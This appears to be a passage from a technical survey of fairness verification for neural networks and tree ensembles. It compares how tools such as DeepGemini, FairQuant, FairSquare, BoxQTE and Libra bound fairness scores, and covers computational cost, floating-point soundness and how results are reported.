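The hiring network's run ended with 80% of the domain certified, 16.7% proved unfair and 3.3% undecided. The true score is therefore at least 80%, because that share is certified, and at most 83.3%, because the rest is proved unfair. A bank that requires a score above 95% can accept a network whose lower bound is above 95%, but it needs an upper bound to reject one. DeepGemini computes only a lower bound, so it can't show that a network falls short of 95%, however long it runs.

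### Why the certified share can't exceed the true score

Let $F$ be the set of inputs that the network treats fairly, and let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the regions that the loop has proved fair. Because the proofs are sound, every one of these regions lies inside $F$. Because the regions don't overlap, their sizes add up to the size of their union. So

$$\frac{|R_1| + \dots + |R_k|}{|X|} = \frac{|R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_k|}{|X|} \le \frac{|F|}{|X|}$$

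and the right-hand side is the fairness score. It makes no difference when the loop stops, how it chose its cuts or what is left in the queue. Xie and colleagues give essentially the same proof in words for DeepGemini. It also works for weighted scores, with probability in place of size.

The condition about overlap needs some care when attributes are whole numbers. FairQuant's pseudocode cuts an interval at its midpoint and puts the midpoint in both halves. That is harmless for continuous attributes, since a shared edge has no volume. But interview scores from 1 to 5 would become 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and a loop that counted whole numbers would certify the six pairs with a score of 3 twice. In the hiring example, this mistake alone would raise the certified share from 80% to 100%. (The published example avoids it by cutting the scores into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5.)

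The same argument works for unfairness. Regions that are unfair throughout lie outside $F$, so their total share can't exceed the true unfair share. Kim and colleagues state both halves as one theorem, and together they give

$$\text{certified share} \ \le\ \text{true score} \ \le\ 1 - \text{falsified share}$$

The width of this range is the undecided share.

### What 194 counterexamples prove about GC-3

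On the German Credit network GC-3, with age protected, Fairify found counterexamples in 194 of 201 regions and proved six others fair. Each counterexample accounts for only one pair, and 194 pairs make up less than a trillionth of a domain with over 435 trillion possible individuals. The counterexamples therefore show little more than that the score is below 100%, and don't imply that the network is about 97% unfair. Together with the six fair regions, they place the score between 3% and 100%.

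FairQuant certified 58.44% of the same domain as fair. If Fairify's regions are equal in size, as Kim and colleagues assume when they compute its percentages, the seven regions without a counterexample cover 3.5% of the domain. At least 55% of the domain must therefore be fair but lie in regions where Fairify found a counterexample, so most of the 97% counted as unfair is fair.

Collecting more counterexamples barely lowers the upper bound. FairQuant found 25,963 for GC-3, which is less than a billionth of the domain. Lowering the bound by one percentage point would require more than four trillion unfair individuals, which would take 50 days to find at a million per second. With continuous attributes, no finite number of counterexamples lowers the bound, because a point has no volume.

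Very small domains are an exception. In COMPAS, each counterexample lowers the upper bound by 0.16 percentage points. On the network compas-1, Fairify certified 16 of 20 regions and found two counterexamples, so the score is between 80% and 99.68%.

### FairQuant's upper bound in practice

Zhao and colleagues say that the CEGAR approach of DeepGemini and FairQuant "can provide only lower bounds". This is true of DeepGemini, which adds up fair regions and stores counterexamples as single points. It is also true of CegarQuant for as long as it is running. FairQuant, however, can prove a whole region unfair, and so has an upper bound by construction. These are its results on the 32 test networks:

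| Networks | Certified | Falsified | Upper bound on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 Bank Marketing | 83.65% to 96.44% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 German Credit | 32.67% to 99.80% | 0% | 100% |
| 12 Adult | 19.12% to 91.13% | 0% | 100% |
| 7 COMPAS | 97.27% to 98.23% | 1.76% to 2.72% | equal to the lower bound, apart from rounding |

So the claim is wrong about FairQuant's method, but it does describe the results on 25 of the 32 networks. FairQuant found counterexamples in every network, but on those 25 it did not prove any region unfair for every input in the region.

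One reason is that a wholly unfair region has to be small. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the attributes, and being male lowers it by $g$. To prove a region unfair, we must use the bounds to show that every woman in it is above the cut-off and every man is below it. This requires the output to vary by less than $g$ among the women in the region. The size of a fair region is limited only by its distance from the decision boundaries.

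If all 12 of Adult's unprotected attributes affect the output equally, 15 evenly spread cuts leave nine of them at half their range and three at a quarter, so the output still varies within a region by 5.25 times the full effect of one attribute. Gender would need a larger effect than five other attributes combined before any region at that depth could be unfair throughout. Real networks weight attributes unequally, and FairQuant cuts the influential ones more often, so the actual threshold is lower, but gender would still need a large effect.

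The sampling rule loosens the upper bound further. If a region at depth 15 is wholly unfair but the bounds can't yet prove it, the first sample is always a counterexample, and FairQuant stops cutting it. A wholly unfair region at depth 16 is tested only if its parent passed ten samples without a counterexample. Since that region is half of the parent, the chance of this is at most $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Raising the maximum depth would therefore do little for the upper bound unless FairQuant also started sampling later.

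Neither problem affects COMPAS, because about ten halvings split its roughly 625 cases into single ones. A single case is either fair or unfair, so nothing stays undecided. In all seven networks, the falsified share is exactly 0.16% times the number of counterexamples, which suggests that FairQuant proved unfairness only for single cases. German Credit would need about 48 halvings to reach single cases.

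### Adding an upper bound to a solver-based loop

DeepGemini could get an upper bound from its existing two-copy network. After finding a counterexample in a region, it would search for an applicant who gets the same decision in both copies. For the loan network, this means searching for $d > 0$ and $d' > 0$, then for $d \le 0$ and $d' \le 0$. If neither search finds such an applicant, the whole region is unfair, and the loop can count it and stop cutting it. In the income example, the loop could stop cutting the region from 46 to 54. This method requires up to two more searches for each region with a counterexample.

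With three protected groups, the opposite search needs three copies of the network, because an applicant is treated fairly only if all three decisions agree. Checking one pair of groups at a time would still be sound, but it would miss regions where different applicants are treated unfairly for different pairs.

A tolerance causes a more serious problem. To certify a region as fair, the solver runs one search for an applicant and a permitted counterpart who get different decisions, and must show that no such pair exists. To prove the region unfair, it has to show that for every applicant there is some permitted counterpart who gets a different decision, and this counterpart may differ between applicants. An ordinary query can't express this combination of "for every" and "there is".

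A whole region fails the robustness test if one fixed change, within the tolerance, flips the decision for every applicant in it. In the earlier example, the refused applicants have incomes from 49.2 to 49.8, the cut-off is 50 and the tolerance is 1. Adding 0.9 to every income gives 50.1 to 50.7, where the network approves everyone, so the whole region fails. The solver's counterexample could supply the change to try, and would then provide information about the rest of the region, which it otherwise does not.

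The CegarQuant variant that cuts tree ensembles at the trees' own thresholds can also end with an exact score. Once a region contains no more thresholds, the ensemble gives the same output for all inputs in it that share a protected-attribute value. If there is no tolerance, one counterexample then means that the entire region is unfair. On the Bank data with age protected, this variant ran to completion, so its final lower bound of 91.83% is the true score and therefore also an upper bound. If the loop stops earlier, the distance between the lower bound and the true score is unknown.

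### FairSquare and the hiring program

Two-sided bounds predate DeepGemini and FairQuant. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented FairSquare, a tool that bounds the probability of an outcome when applicants come from a given population. It describes the program's behaviour as a logical formula, which corresponds to a region of the input space. A solver then finds non-overlapping boxes inside that region one at a time, and their combined probability is a lower bound. For the upper bound, *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) runs the same procedure on the negated formula, which finds boxes outside the region. The boxes also serve as a certificate, because an outsider can check that each one is inside or outside the region as claimed and add up the probabilities again.

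Group fairness measures need both a lower and an upper bound on each group's rate. Suppose a tool has proved that a network approves between 30% and 34% of women and between 45% and 50% of men. The ratio of the two rates is then at least 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 and at most 0.34/0.45 = 0.76, so the network fails demographic parity at the usual threshold of 0.8. With only the two lower bounds, 30% and 45%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.30 to 2.22, because the lower bound on a ratio depends on the upper bound of its denominator, and the upper bound on a ratio depends on the upper bound of its numerator.

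Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring program. It hires anyone from the five top-ranked colleges, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. The program does not take ethnicity as an input, but in the population model minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare checks whether the minority hiring rate is more than 0.9 times the rate for everyone else. As it finds more boxes, the upper bound on the ratio drops below 0.9, which proves that the program fails. When the program multiplies experience by five before subtracting college rank, the lower bound rises above 0.9 and the program passes.

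### The branch-and-bound verifier of Boetius and colleagues

FairSquare calls a solver for every box, which is slow. Boetius and colleagues replaced these calls with the fast output bounds used in ordinary network verification. Their algorithm starts from the bounds 0 and 1 on the probability that an input satisfies some property, then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of the most probable unsettled boxes.
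2. Compute bounds on the network's output for each box.
3. If a box satisfies the property throughout, add its probability to the lower bound. If it violates the property throughout, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut the remaining boxes in two and put the halves back.

This is nearly the same as FairQuant's loop, but it has no depth limits and doesn't abandon a box because of a counterexample. The two bounds provably converge to the true probability if the output bounds tighten to a single value as a box shrinks, every attribute is eventually split, and every box with non-zero probability is eventually processed. An input away from the decision boundary then ends up in a box small enough to settle, so only the boundary stays unsettled.

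The boundary must have zero probability, because a ReLU network can output a constant over a whole region, and if that constant equals the cut-off, the bounds may never settle the region. Moving the cut-off by a tiny amount solves this. A similar problem can arise when a ratio of exactly 0.8 is tested against 0.8, since the bounds may close in on it from both sides without ever deciding the test.

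The cut-selection rule that worked best in the experiments doesn't meet the second condition, because it can skip an attribute forever. Boetius and colleagues therefore also offer a version that cuts the longest side at every $k$-th level. The proof covers this version, which performs about as well.

They compared their verifier with FairSquare on FairSquare's benchmark, which has three networks with one or two hidden neurons and two or three inputs. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, their verifier solved four more problems than FairSquare. On the problems that both tools solved, its median time was 4 seconds, against 44 for FairSquare, and its longest was 17 seconds, against 657. These networks are so small that the comparison shows little beyond the time it takes to call a solver for every box.

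SpaceScanner, a 2020 tool by Converse and colleagues, divides the inputs into polytopes instead of boxes, using concolic execution, which runs a program on concrete inputs and records the conditions that each run satisfied. Polytopes can follow a slanted decision boundary exactly, but their volumes are harder to compute. Both tools were tested on one of the *Reluplex* collision-avoidance networks, with two inputs varying slightly around a reference point. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on average to bound the probability of one output class, and the newer verifier took 21 seconds on a weaker computer. SpaceScanner's code isn't public, so its times come from the original publication, which used different reference points. The choice of points probably doesn't explain a roughly hundredfold difference.

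The most useful results for judging two-sided bounds measure how often three collision-avoidance networks violate a safety property. Another tool, ProVe_SLR, computed the exact values in 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $N_{4,3}$ | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| $N_{4,9}$ | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
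| $N_{5,8}$ | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

After ten seconds, the bounds prove that all three networks have a violation rate below 5%. Within an hour, they also prove that the second network's rate is below 1% and that the other two networks' rates are not.

These networks have only five inputs. The verifier also determined within an hour whether demographic parity held for seven of eight census problems, which had one to eight attributes and used networks with ten hidden neurons. It timed out on the eighth, which has 2.4 billion possible inputs.

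The method could in principle bound the individual fairness score too. In the two-copy network, an applicant is treated fairly when $\max(\min(d, d'), \min(-d, -d'))$ is above zero, and the verifier accepts properties built from minimums and maximums. Boetius and colleagues unsurprisingly didn't try this, since they reject the standard. The slanted boundaries and high-dimensional boxes that left FairQuant with an upper bound of 100% would still be a problem.

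### BoxQTE's bounds for tree ensembles

Zhao and colleagues used the structure of tree ensembles to get both lower and upper bounds. Each path through a decision tree, from the first question to a final value, describes a box of inputs. Choosing one path from every tree and intersecting their boxes gives a smaller box, in which every input gets the same prediction with the same confidence. Their example has three trees with three, four and two paths, so there are 24 combinations. One combination gives the box with incomes from 300 to 600, ages below 50 and two of the race categories. The trees contribute 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, so everyone in this box is approved with a confidence of about 0.91.

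These boxes turn a single counterexample into a region of known size. Suppose the solver returns a pair whose first member lies in box $B$ and whose second lies in box $B'$. The two boxes have opposite predictions, so every input in $B$ that a permitted change can move into $B'$ is also unfair. For each unprotected attribute, these inputs are the part of $B$'s interval that overlaps with the interval of $B'$ widened by the tolerance:

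$$[l_i,\ r_i) \ \cap\ [l'_i - \epsilon_i,\ r'_i + \epsilon_i)$$

If $B$ covers incomes from 300 to 600, $B'$ covers 500 to 700 and the tolerance is 20, widening $B'$ by the tolerance gives 480 to 720, which overlaps $B$ from 480 to 600. The widening accounts for the requirement that a counterpart exists, which an ordinary query can't express. Protected attributes have a separate rule, because at least one of them has to change.

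BoxQTE keeps asking the solver for further boxes $B'$ until there are none left, then measures the union of the unfair parts of $B$, which may overlap. It tracks four sizes: the whole domain $T_X$, the boxes found so far with confidence at or below the threshold, $T_{\text{low}}$, the more confident boxes it has finished examining, $T_{\text{done}}$, and the unfair part of those finished boxes, $T_{\text{unfair}}$. At any moment,

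$$\frac{T_{\text{done}} - T_{\text{unfair}}}{T_X - T_{\text{low}}} \ \le\ \text{score} \ \le\ \frac{T_X - T_{\text{low}} - T_{\text{unfair}}}{T_X - T_{\text{low}}}$$

Suppose the domain has size 100, and BoxQTE has classified 10 as low-confidence, 54 as confident and fair, and 6 as confident and unfair, leaving 30 unknown. In the worst case, the unknown part is all confident and unfair, and the score is 54/90, or 60%. In the best case, it is all confident and fair, and the score is 84/90, or 93.3%. If some of the unknown part has low confidence, it drops out of the calculation and the score falls between these two values. Without a confidence threshold, $T_{\text{low}}$ is zero and the formulas reduce to FairQuant's certified share and one minus its falsified share.

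BoxQTE has a finite number of boxes to classify, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds closes once it has classified them all. The number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, but the gap closed in all 25 settings that Zhao and colleagues used to compare BoxQTE with CegarQuant.

The BoxQTE paper explains that the method is specific to trees because neural networks have continuous decision boundaries, but this is only part of the reason. Like a tree, a ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many pieces, one for each pattern of active units that can occur. However, the network's output still varies within a piece, and the decision boundary can cut through it at a slant. Neither the piece nor its unfair part is usually a box, so measuring them requires computing the volumes of polytopes, as SpaceScanner does. A neural version of BoxQTE is therefore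 possible, but it would lose the fast volume calculation that makes the method practical.

### Floating-point error

All these guarantees hold for exact arithmetic, not for the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that rounding every bound outward, as ReluVal does, isn't enough, because the bounds then contain the network's exact output but not necessarily the deployed network's output. The paper presents networks that detect the precision and order of operations on the computer they run on and change their behaviour to match. These networks misled every verifier tested.

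The network file often doesn't settle the matter either. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), common exchange formats hide the number types and numerical optimisations of the final system. The paper's example is SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

How much this matters depends on who supplied the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations without rounding. It certifies an image when it calculates that no small change to the image can alter the network's answer. For three normally trained image networks, a search found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances people normally use.

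Murray then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling this in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the change has almost no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors outweigh the small differences between class scores. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. In an equivalent attack on a network for colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

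These tests concern robustness around single images, but a fairness loop has the same weakness because it also relies on the sign of an exact output. Murray computes a limit on how far the rounded outputs can stray from the exact ones, and requires that much extra margin before certifying an image. FairQuant could do the same by requiring outputs above $\eta$ or below $-\eta$, instead of above or below 0, where $\eta$ is the limit for a region. For a normally trained network, this would probably reduce the certified share only slightly. For weights from an untrusted supplier, it could reduce the share a lot, by removing regions that were never safe to count as certified.

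Adding up the regions' probabilities can also introduce rounding errors. Repeated halving produces shares such as 1/32,768, which a computer can add exactly, but probabilities from a population model generally have to be rounded. Boetius and colleagues say that a practical tool must account for this and that theirs doesn't yet.

### Reporting a score

Comparing networks by certified share alone can be misleading. FairQuant certified 91.13% of the domain for the Adult network AC-9 and 19.12% for AC-5, but AC-5 could still be the fairer of the two, because the proven ranges are 91.13% to 100% and 19.12% to 100%. The results don't prove any ranking among the 25 networks whose upper bound is 100%. The seven COMPAS networks can be ranked. For example, compas-5 has a higher score, at about 98.2%, than compas-1, at about 97.3%.

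A published result should therefore give the certified, falsified and undecided shares, and include a note that "undecided" doesn't mean unfair. Readers also need the protected attribute, the range and weighting of every input, any tolerance or confidence threshold, and the rule for ties, because each of these changes the quantity being measured. They need the time and depth limits to judge whether more computation might narrow the range between the lower and upper bounds, and the number format and the software that will run the network to judge whether the proof applies to the deployed system.

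For GC-3, the central statement would read: "With age protected, no tolerance and every input in the box weighted equally, the fairness score is between 58.44% and 100%. The run used a maximum depth of 20, with sampling from depth 15, and left 41.55% undecided."

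## Why repeated splitting becomes expensive

FairQuant spent 11 seconds on the Adult network AC-8, which has only ten hidden neurons, and reached its depth limits with 33.49% of the domain undecided. These limits are settings that can be raised to let FairQuant split further. The added running time depends on how many regions the loop has to test and how long each test takes. The number of regions depends mostly on how many attributes the network uses, and the time per test depends mostly on the size of the network.

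### Counting the boxes on a boundary

Suppose the loop has halved each of $d$ unprotected attributes $k$ times, which divides the domain into a grid of $2^{kd}$ equal boxes. With two attributes and three halvings, that is an 8 × 8 grid of 64 boxes, and a straight decision boundary touches at most 15 of them. With three attributes, the grid has 512 boxes in 64 columns, and a flat boundary typically touches one to three boxes in each column. In general there are $2^{k(d-1)}$ columns, and the boundary passes through a few boxes in each, so

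$$\text{boxes touching the boundary} \approx C \cdot 2^{k(d-1)}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the slope and extent of the boundary, but not on $k$. If all attributes are scaled to the same range and a flat boundary $\sum w_i x_i = t$ crosses every column, $C$ is about $\sum |w_i| / \max_i |w_i|$, which is between 1 and $d$.

Each box is $2^{-kd}$ of the domain, so the boxes on the boundary make up a share of about

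$$\frac{C \cdot 2^{k(d-1)}}{2^{kd}} = C \cdot 2^{-k}$$

To halve this share, the loop has to halve every attribute once more, which multiplies the number of boundary boxes by $2^{d-1}$:

| Attributes to split | Example | Growth in boxes when the undecided share halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the income rule | none |
| 2 | the hiring network with fractional inputs | 2 times |
| 5 | the collision-avoidance networks | 16 times |
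| 12 | Adult | 2,048 times |
| 19 | German Credit | 262,144 times |

For AC-8, halving the undecided share once would increase the running time from 11 seconds to more than six hours. Halving it again would take about a year and a half. These figures are rough because they treat all 12 attributes as continuous and equally important. The formula is also accurate only for small boxes, and the boxes are still large after fewer than two cuts per attribute. But the figures give an idea of how much longer it would take to get the better results that Kim and colleagues expect from higher depth limits.

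Tighter bounds reduce $C$ but don't change the exponent. Boetius and colleagues prove that the output interval from CROWN, the bounding method in their verifier, narrows at least in proportion to the width of the box. The boxes that CROWN can't decide therefore normally lie in a band around the boundary that thins as the boxes shrink. A looser method has a thicker band, which adds boxes to each column without increasing the number of columns. An exact solver removes the band, but it still can't certify a box that overlaps the edge of the unfair area.

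If the number of boxes grows as $2^{k(d-1)}$ while the undecided share shrinks as $2^{-k}$, then 60 times as much computation on five inputs should narrow the bounds by a factor of roughly $60^{1/4}$, or about 2.8. In the published runs on three collision-avoidance networks, the gap between the bounds on the violation rate narrowed by factors of 2.6, 7.4 and 2.6 between one minute and one hour. The two factors of 2.6 are close to the prediction. The gap for the second network narrowed much more, perhaps because its early bounds were loose almost everywhere and tightened quickly once the boxes were small enough.

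### Attributes with few values

A two-valued attribute can be split only once. After that, it adds nothing more to the growth, so the exponent eventually depends only on the attributes that still have many values left.

Suppose eight of 12 attributes have two values each and the other four are continuous. The eight produce at most 256 combinations, and within each combination the loop splits only the four continuous attributes, so halving the undecided share multiplies the number of boxes by 8 instead of 2,048. After four halvings of each continuous attribute, about a million boxes touch the boundary, compared with about 18 trillion if all 12 attributes were continuous (both times $C$).

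Splitting helps less when an attribute's categories have no natural order. The verifier by Boetius and colleagues splits off one category at a time, so it can take 49 cuts to isolate a value of an attribute with 50 categories. If the 50 values were ordered numbers, halving the remaining values each time would isolate any of them in at most six cuts.

Attributes that barely affect the output also reduce the amount of splitting needed, provided the splitting rule avoids them. The boundary runs almost parallel to their axes, so a box can span their whole range and still lie on one side. A rule that picks attributes at random will split on them anyway, which doubles the number of boxes and leaves almost all of them undecided.

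### The unfair interior

FairQuant's test can eventually settle every box except the boundary boxes. DeepGemini can't record a region as unfair throughout, so it also keeps splitting the inside of the unfair area. If a share $u$ of the domain is unfair, about $u \cdot 2^{kd}$ boxes lie in that area, and each round of halvings multiplies their number by $2^d$. They outnumber the boundary boxes once $2^k$ exceeds $C/u$.

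For five attributes, with 5% of the domain unfair and $C = 2$, the numbers are:

| Halvings of each attribute | Boxes on the boundary | Boxes in the unfair area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8,192 | 1,638 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 1.7 million |
| 7 | 537 million | 1.7 billion |

The example with income cut-offs of 45 and 55 has two boundary points, and 10% of its domain is unfair, so the formula gives a crossing between four and five halvings. In the actual run, the two counts became equal at depth 5. In the table's example with 12 attributes, the counts would cross only when the grid had more than $10^{19}$ boxes. No loop will reach that size, so this waste matters most for networks with few inputs or a large unfair share.

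Some of these queries finish quickly. On German Credit, the solver behind DeepGemini answered queries about deliberately biased networks in an average of 0.66 seconds, compared with 5.94 seconds for networks trained on the fair version of the data. It found counterexamples in most of the biased networks, and a search can stop as soon as it finds one. But on COMPAS, the averages were 88 seconds for the biased networks and 94 seconds for the others, so a region full of counterexamples isn't always quick to process.

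### Why one exact query can be slow

*Reluplex* showed that exact verification is NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU unit can evaluate that clause:

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b - (1 - c))$$

A clause has value 1 if at least one of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The values of $m$ clauses add up to $m$ exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches $m$ can therefore decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause, and no known algorithm does that in polynomial time for every list of clauses.

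A fairness score requires counting the inputs that violate a property, which is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that this counting problem is #P-complete. (#P is the class of problems that consist of counting the solutions to an NP problem.) The proof reuses the reduction from *Reluplex*, which works for counting because each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input.

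A small change extends the construction to individual fairness. The network takes a gender input $s$, either 0 or 1, and computes the sum of the clause values, minus $m$, minus 0.5, plus $s$. It approves applicants whose output is above zero, so it refuses everyone with $s = 0$ and approves an applicant with $s = 1$ if and only if the other inputs satisfy every clause. The unfairly treated inputs are then exactly the satisfying assignments, so anyone who knew the exact fairness score could calculate how many there are.

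*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes recent attempts to approximate the answer to the difficulty of counting. But results like these concern the worst case. Boetius and colleagues point out that #P-hardness doesn't determine which problems are solvable in practice. FairQuant, for example, computed the exact score for all seven COMPAS networks.

### DeepGemini's query times

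Xie and colleagues timed single queries on networks with four hidden layers. For COMPAS, they asked whether race could change the prediction for women under 25. For German Credit, they asked whether age could change it for people who hold a house. Each figure below is an average over ten networks, in seconds:

| Neurons per layer | COMPAS, fair data | COMPAS, biased data | German Credit, fair data | German Credit, biased data |
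| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.91 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 69.68 | 37.0 | 2.54 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 213.34 | 225.96 | 14.65 | 1.23 |

Query times generally rise with network size, but unevenly. On the fair COMPAS data, going from 10 to 20 neurons per layer multiplied the time by more than 400, while going from 20 to 30 only tripled it. At 30 neurons per layer, COMPAS queries took about 15 times as long as German Credit queries on the fair data and about 184 times as long on the biased data, even though German Credit has more inputs. Each row covers only ten networks and doesn't separate times by verdict, so the figures are too coarse to fit a growth law.

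Slow queries quickly exhaust a time budget. At 0.16 seconds per query, half an hour allows about 11,000 queries, enough for 12 rounds of cuts across the whole domain. At 213 seconds per query, it allows eight, enough for two rounds. Later queries tend to be faster because fewer ReLU units are unstable in a small region, but the loop can't skip the early ones.

A faster solver allows few extra rounds of splitting when nearly every region needs to be split. Each round then doubles the number of queries, so a solver that is twice as fast allows only one more round in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up allows about ten more, which is too few to halve each of the 12 unprotected attributes in the Adult dataset once more.

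### Libra's two settings

Libra, the earlier certifier that DeepGemini outperformed on COMPAS, limits the number of boxes with a minimum width $L$ and the work on each box with a threshold $U$ on unstable ReLU units. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a quick first pass that cuts the domain into boxes along the unprotected attributes. The pass stops cutting a box when everyone in it provably gets the same decision, or when at most $U$ ReLU units are still unstable there. In the latter case, an exact analysis takes over and may have to consider up to $2^U$ activation patterns. If a box is already at the minimum width but still has more than $U$ unstable units, Libra leaves it out.

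In one example, a credit network has four hidden units and two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Age is protected, each box may have at most $U = 2$ unstable units, and the minimum box width is $L = 0.25$. All four units are unstable over the whole domain, so Libra halves the range of amounts. The lower half has only one unstable unit, but the upper half has too many and is split again. Amounts from 0.5 to 0.75 are then within the limit. Amounts above 0.75 are not, and that box is already at the minimum width, so it is left out of the exact analysis. The analysis covers the other 75% of the domain and finds that age can change the decision for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75. The fairness score is therefore between 54% and 79%.

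With a larger $U$, more boxes qualify for exact analysis, but each analysis takes more computation. A smaller $L$ allows narrower boxes, which have fewer unstable units, but there can be many more boxes. At $L = 0.25$ an attribute has at most four intervals, so five attributes give up to 1,024 boxes and 12 give nearly 17 million. Libra saves some work by grouping boxes with compatible activation patterns and analysing each group once, and can process the groups in parallel.

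In the half-hour comparison with DeepGemini, Xie and colleagues ran Libra with its default settings, $U = 4$ and $L = 0.25$. The networks had 50 to 250 hidden neurons, so a box had to fix the state of all but four of them before the exact analysis could begin. That is hard to do with boxes that can't be narrower than a quarter of each attribute's range, which may be why Libra spent most of its time on the first pass. It didn't finish at 150 neurons. Kim and colleagues report that Libra needed several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, even on multiple processors. Other settings might have worked better on COMPAS, so DeepGemini's higher average score shows an advantage only over Libra with its default settings.

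DeepGemini's scores didn't fall steadily as the networks grew. With its mixture of saliency maps and random cuts, it certified an average of 48% of the domain at 50 neurons, 70% at 75, 58% at 100, 31% at 150 and 50% at 250. There were only four networks of each size and their true scores may differ, so some of this variation may not come from the tool.

### Inputs and neurons in FairQuant's results

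FairQuant's interval test avoids the exact solver, which makes it easier to see the effect of the number of regions. These eight networks show the range:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| compas-1 | 6 | 24 | 0.01 s | 0% |
| compas-7 | 6 | 10,000 | 101.25 s | 0% |
| AC-8 | 13 | 10 | 11.18 s | 33.49% |
| AC-1 | 13 | 24 | 3.23 s | 9.31% |
| AC-6 | 13 | 24 | 10.20 s | 41.17% |
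| AC-4 | 13 | 200 | 8 min | 75.20% |
| GC-3 | 20 | 9 | 6.77 s | 41.55% |
| GC-4 | 20 | 10 | 0.29 s | 0.34% |

FairQuant left a third of the domain undecided for a network with ten neurons but decided the whole domain for a network with 10,000. COMPAS has only about 625 cases, so the loop soon has nothing left to split, whatever the size of the network. AC-8 has fewer than half as many neurons as compas-1 but took about a thousand times as long, because its domain can be split into far more regions.

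Because all seven networks share the COMPAS domain, their run times are a fair guide to how the time for one test grows with network size. The networks compas-5 and compas-7 both have ten layers, with 2,000 and 10,000 neurons in total. If the layers are equally wide, compas-7 has about 25 times as many weights, and it took 19 times as long. The time for an interval test therefore seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, much more slowly than the number of activation patterns grows.

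Boetius and colleagues found something similar with their own verifier. On census data with four attributes, the network's size had little effect on the run time, even with 10,000 neurons in one layer or ten layers of ten neurons. Adding attributes increased the run time greatly. The verifier took less than 30 minutes with up to seven attributes but timed out at eight. Four attributes allowed only 38,000 possible inputs, and with up to three, running the network on every input was faster than using the verifier. The researchers caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on the four-attribute data, so these networks may not have learned more complicated decision boundaries, and size could matter more on a harder task.

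FairQuant's Adult results suggest such an effect. All 12 networks have the same inputs, and the three with the largest undecided shares (68% to 81%) have 124 to 200 neurons. A larger network can have a more irregular boundary and usually has looser bounds, both of which raise $C$. But size is a poor predictor for any one network. AC-1 and AC-6 each have 24 neurons in two layers, yet FairQuant left 9% of the domain undecided for one and 41% for the other.

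The number of inputs doesn't explain everything either. GC-3 and GC-4 were trained on the same German Credit data and have nearly the same number of neurons, but their undecided shares are 41.55% and 0.34%. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that GC-4 gives almost everyone in the domain the same decision, so hardly any boxes touch its decision boundary. Its accuracy of 70.67% fits this explanation, because 700 of the 1,000 people in the data are good risks, and a classifier that called everybody a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. GC-3 has an accuracy of 75.33%, while GC-5, the only other German Credit network with an undecided share below 1%, has 69.33%.

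If that explanation is right, a short run with a high certified share can mean that the network has learned very little. It is worth comparing the network's accuracy with the share of the most common class before treating such a score as a good result.

### CegarQuant against BoxQTE

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how much computation splitting takes. They compared CegarQuant, their generic version of the loop, with BoxQTE, which uses the boxes that a tree ensemble already defines. The models were ensembles of 50 decision trees, each at most three decisions deep, trained on five datasets. Each tool had 600 seconds for each of 25 settings: ten for fairness without a tolerance, ten for fairness with a tolerance of a tenth of each numerical attribute's range, and five for robustness with the same tolerance. No setting used a confidence threshold.

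BoxQTE found the exact score in all 25 settings, in 131 seconds on average. CegarQuant managed it in five settings when it halved random attributes, in nine when it cut at the trees' own thresholds, and in six when it used thresholds first and random halving afterwards. Three settings were trivial, with a score of 100% that every version proved in under a tenth of a second. Without a tolerance, the other seven went as follows:

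| Dataset and protected attribute | BoxQTE | Random halving | Cuts at thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank, age | 101.9 s | unfinished | 63.2 s |
| COMPAS, race | 34.0 s | 251.6 s | 11.3 s |
| COMPAS, gender | 33.5 s | 126.0 s | 5.1 s |
| Adult, age | 26.4 s | unfinished | 49.8 s |
| German Credit, age | 27.0 s | unfinished | 44.1 s |
| Law school, race | 226.3 s | unfinished | 311.5 s |
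| German Credit, gender | 31.2 s | unfinished | unfinished |

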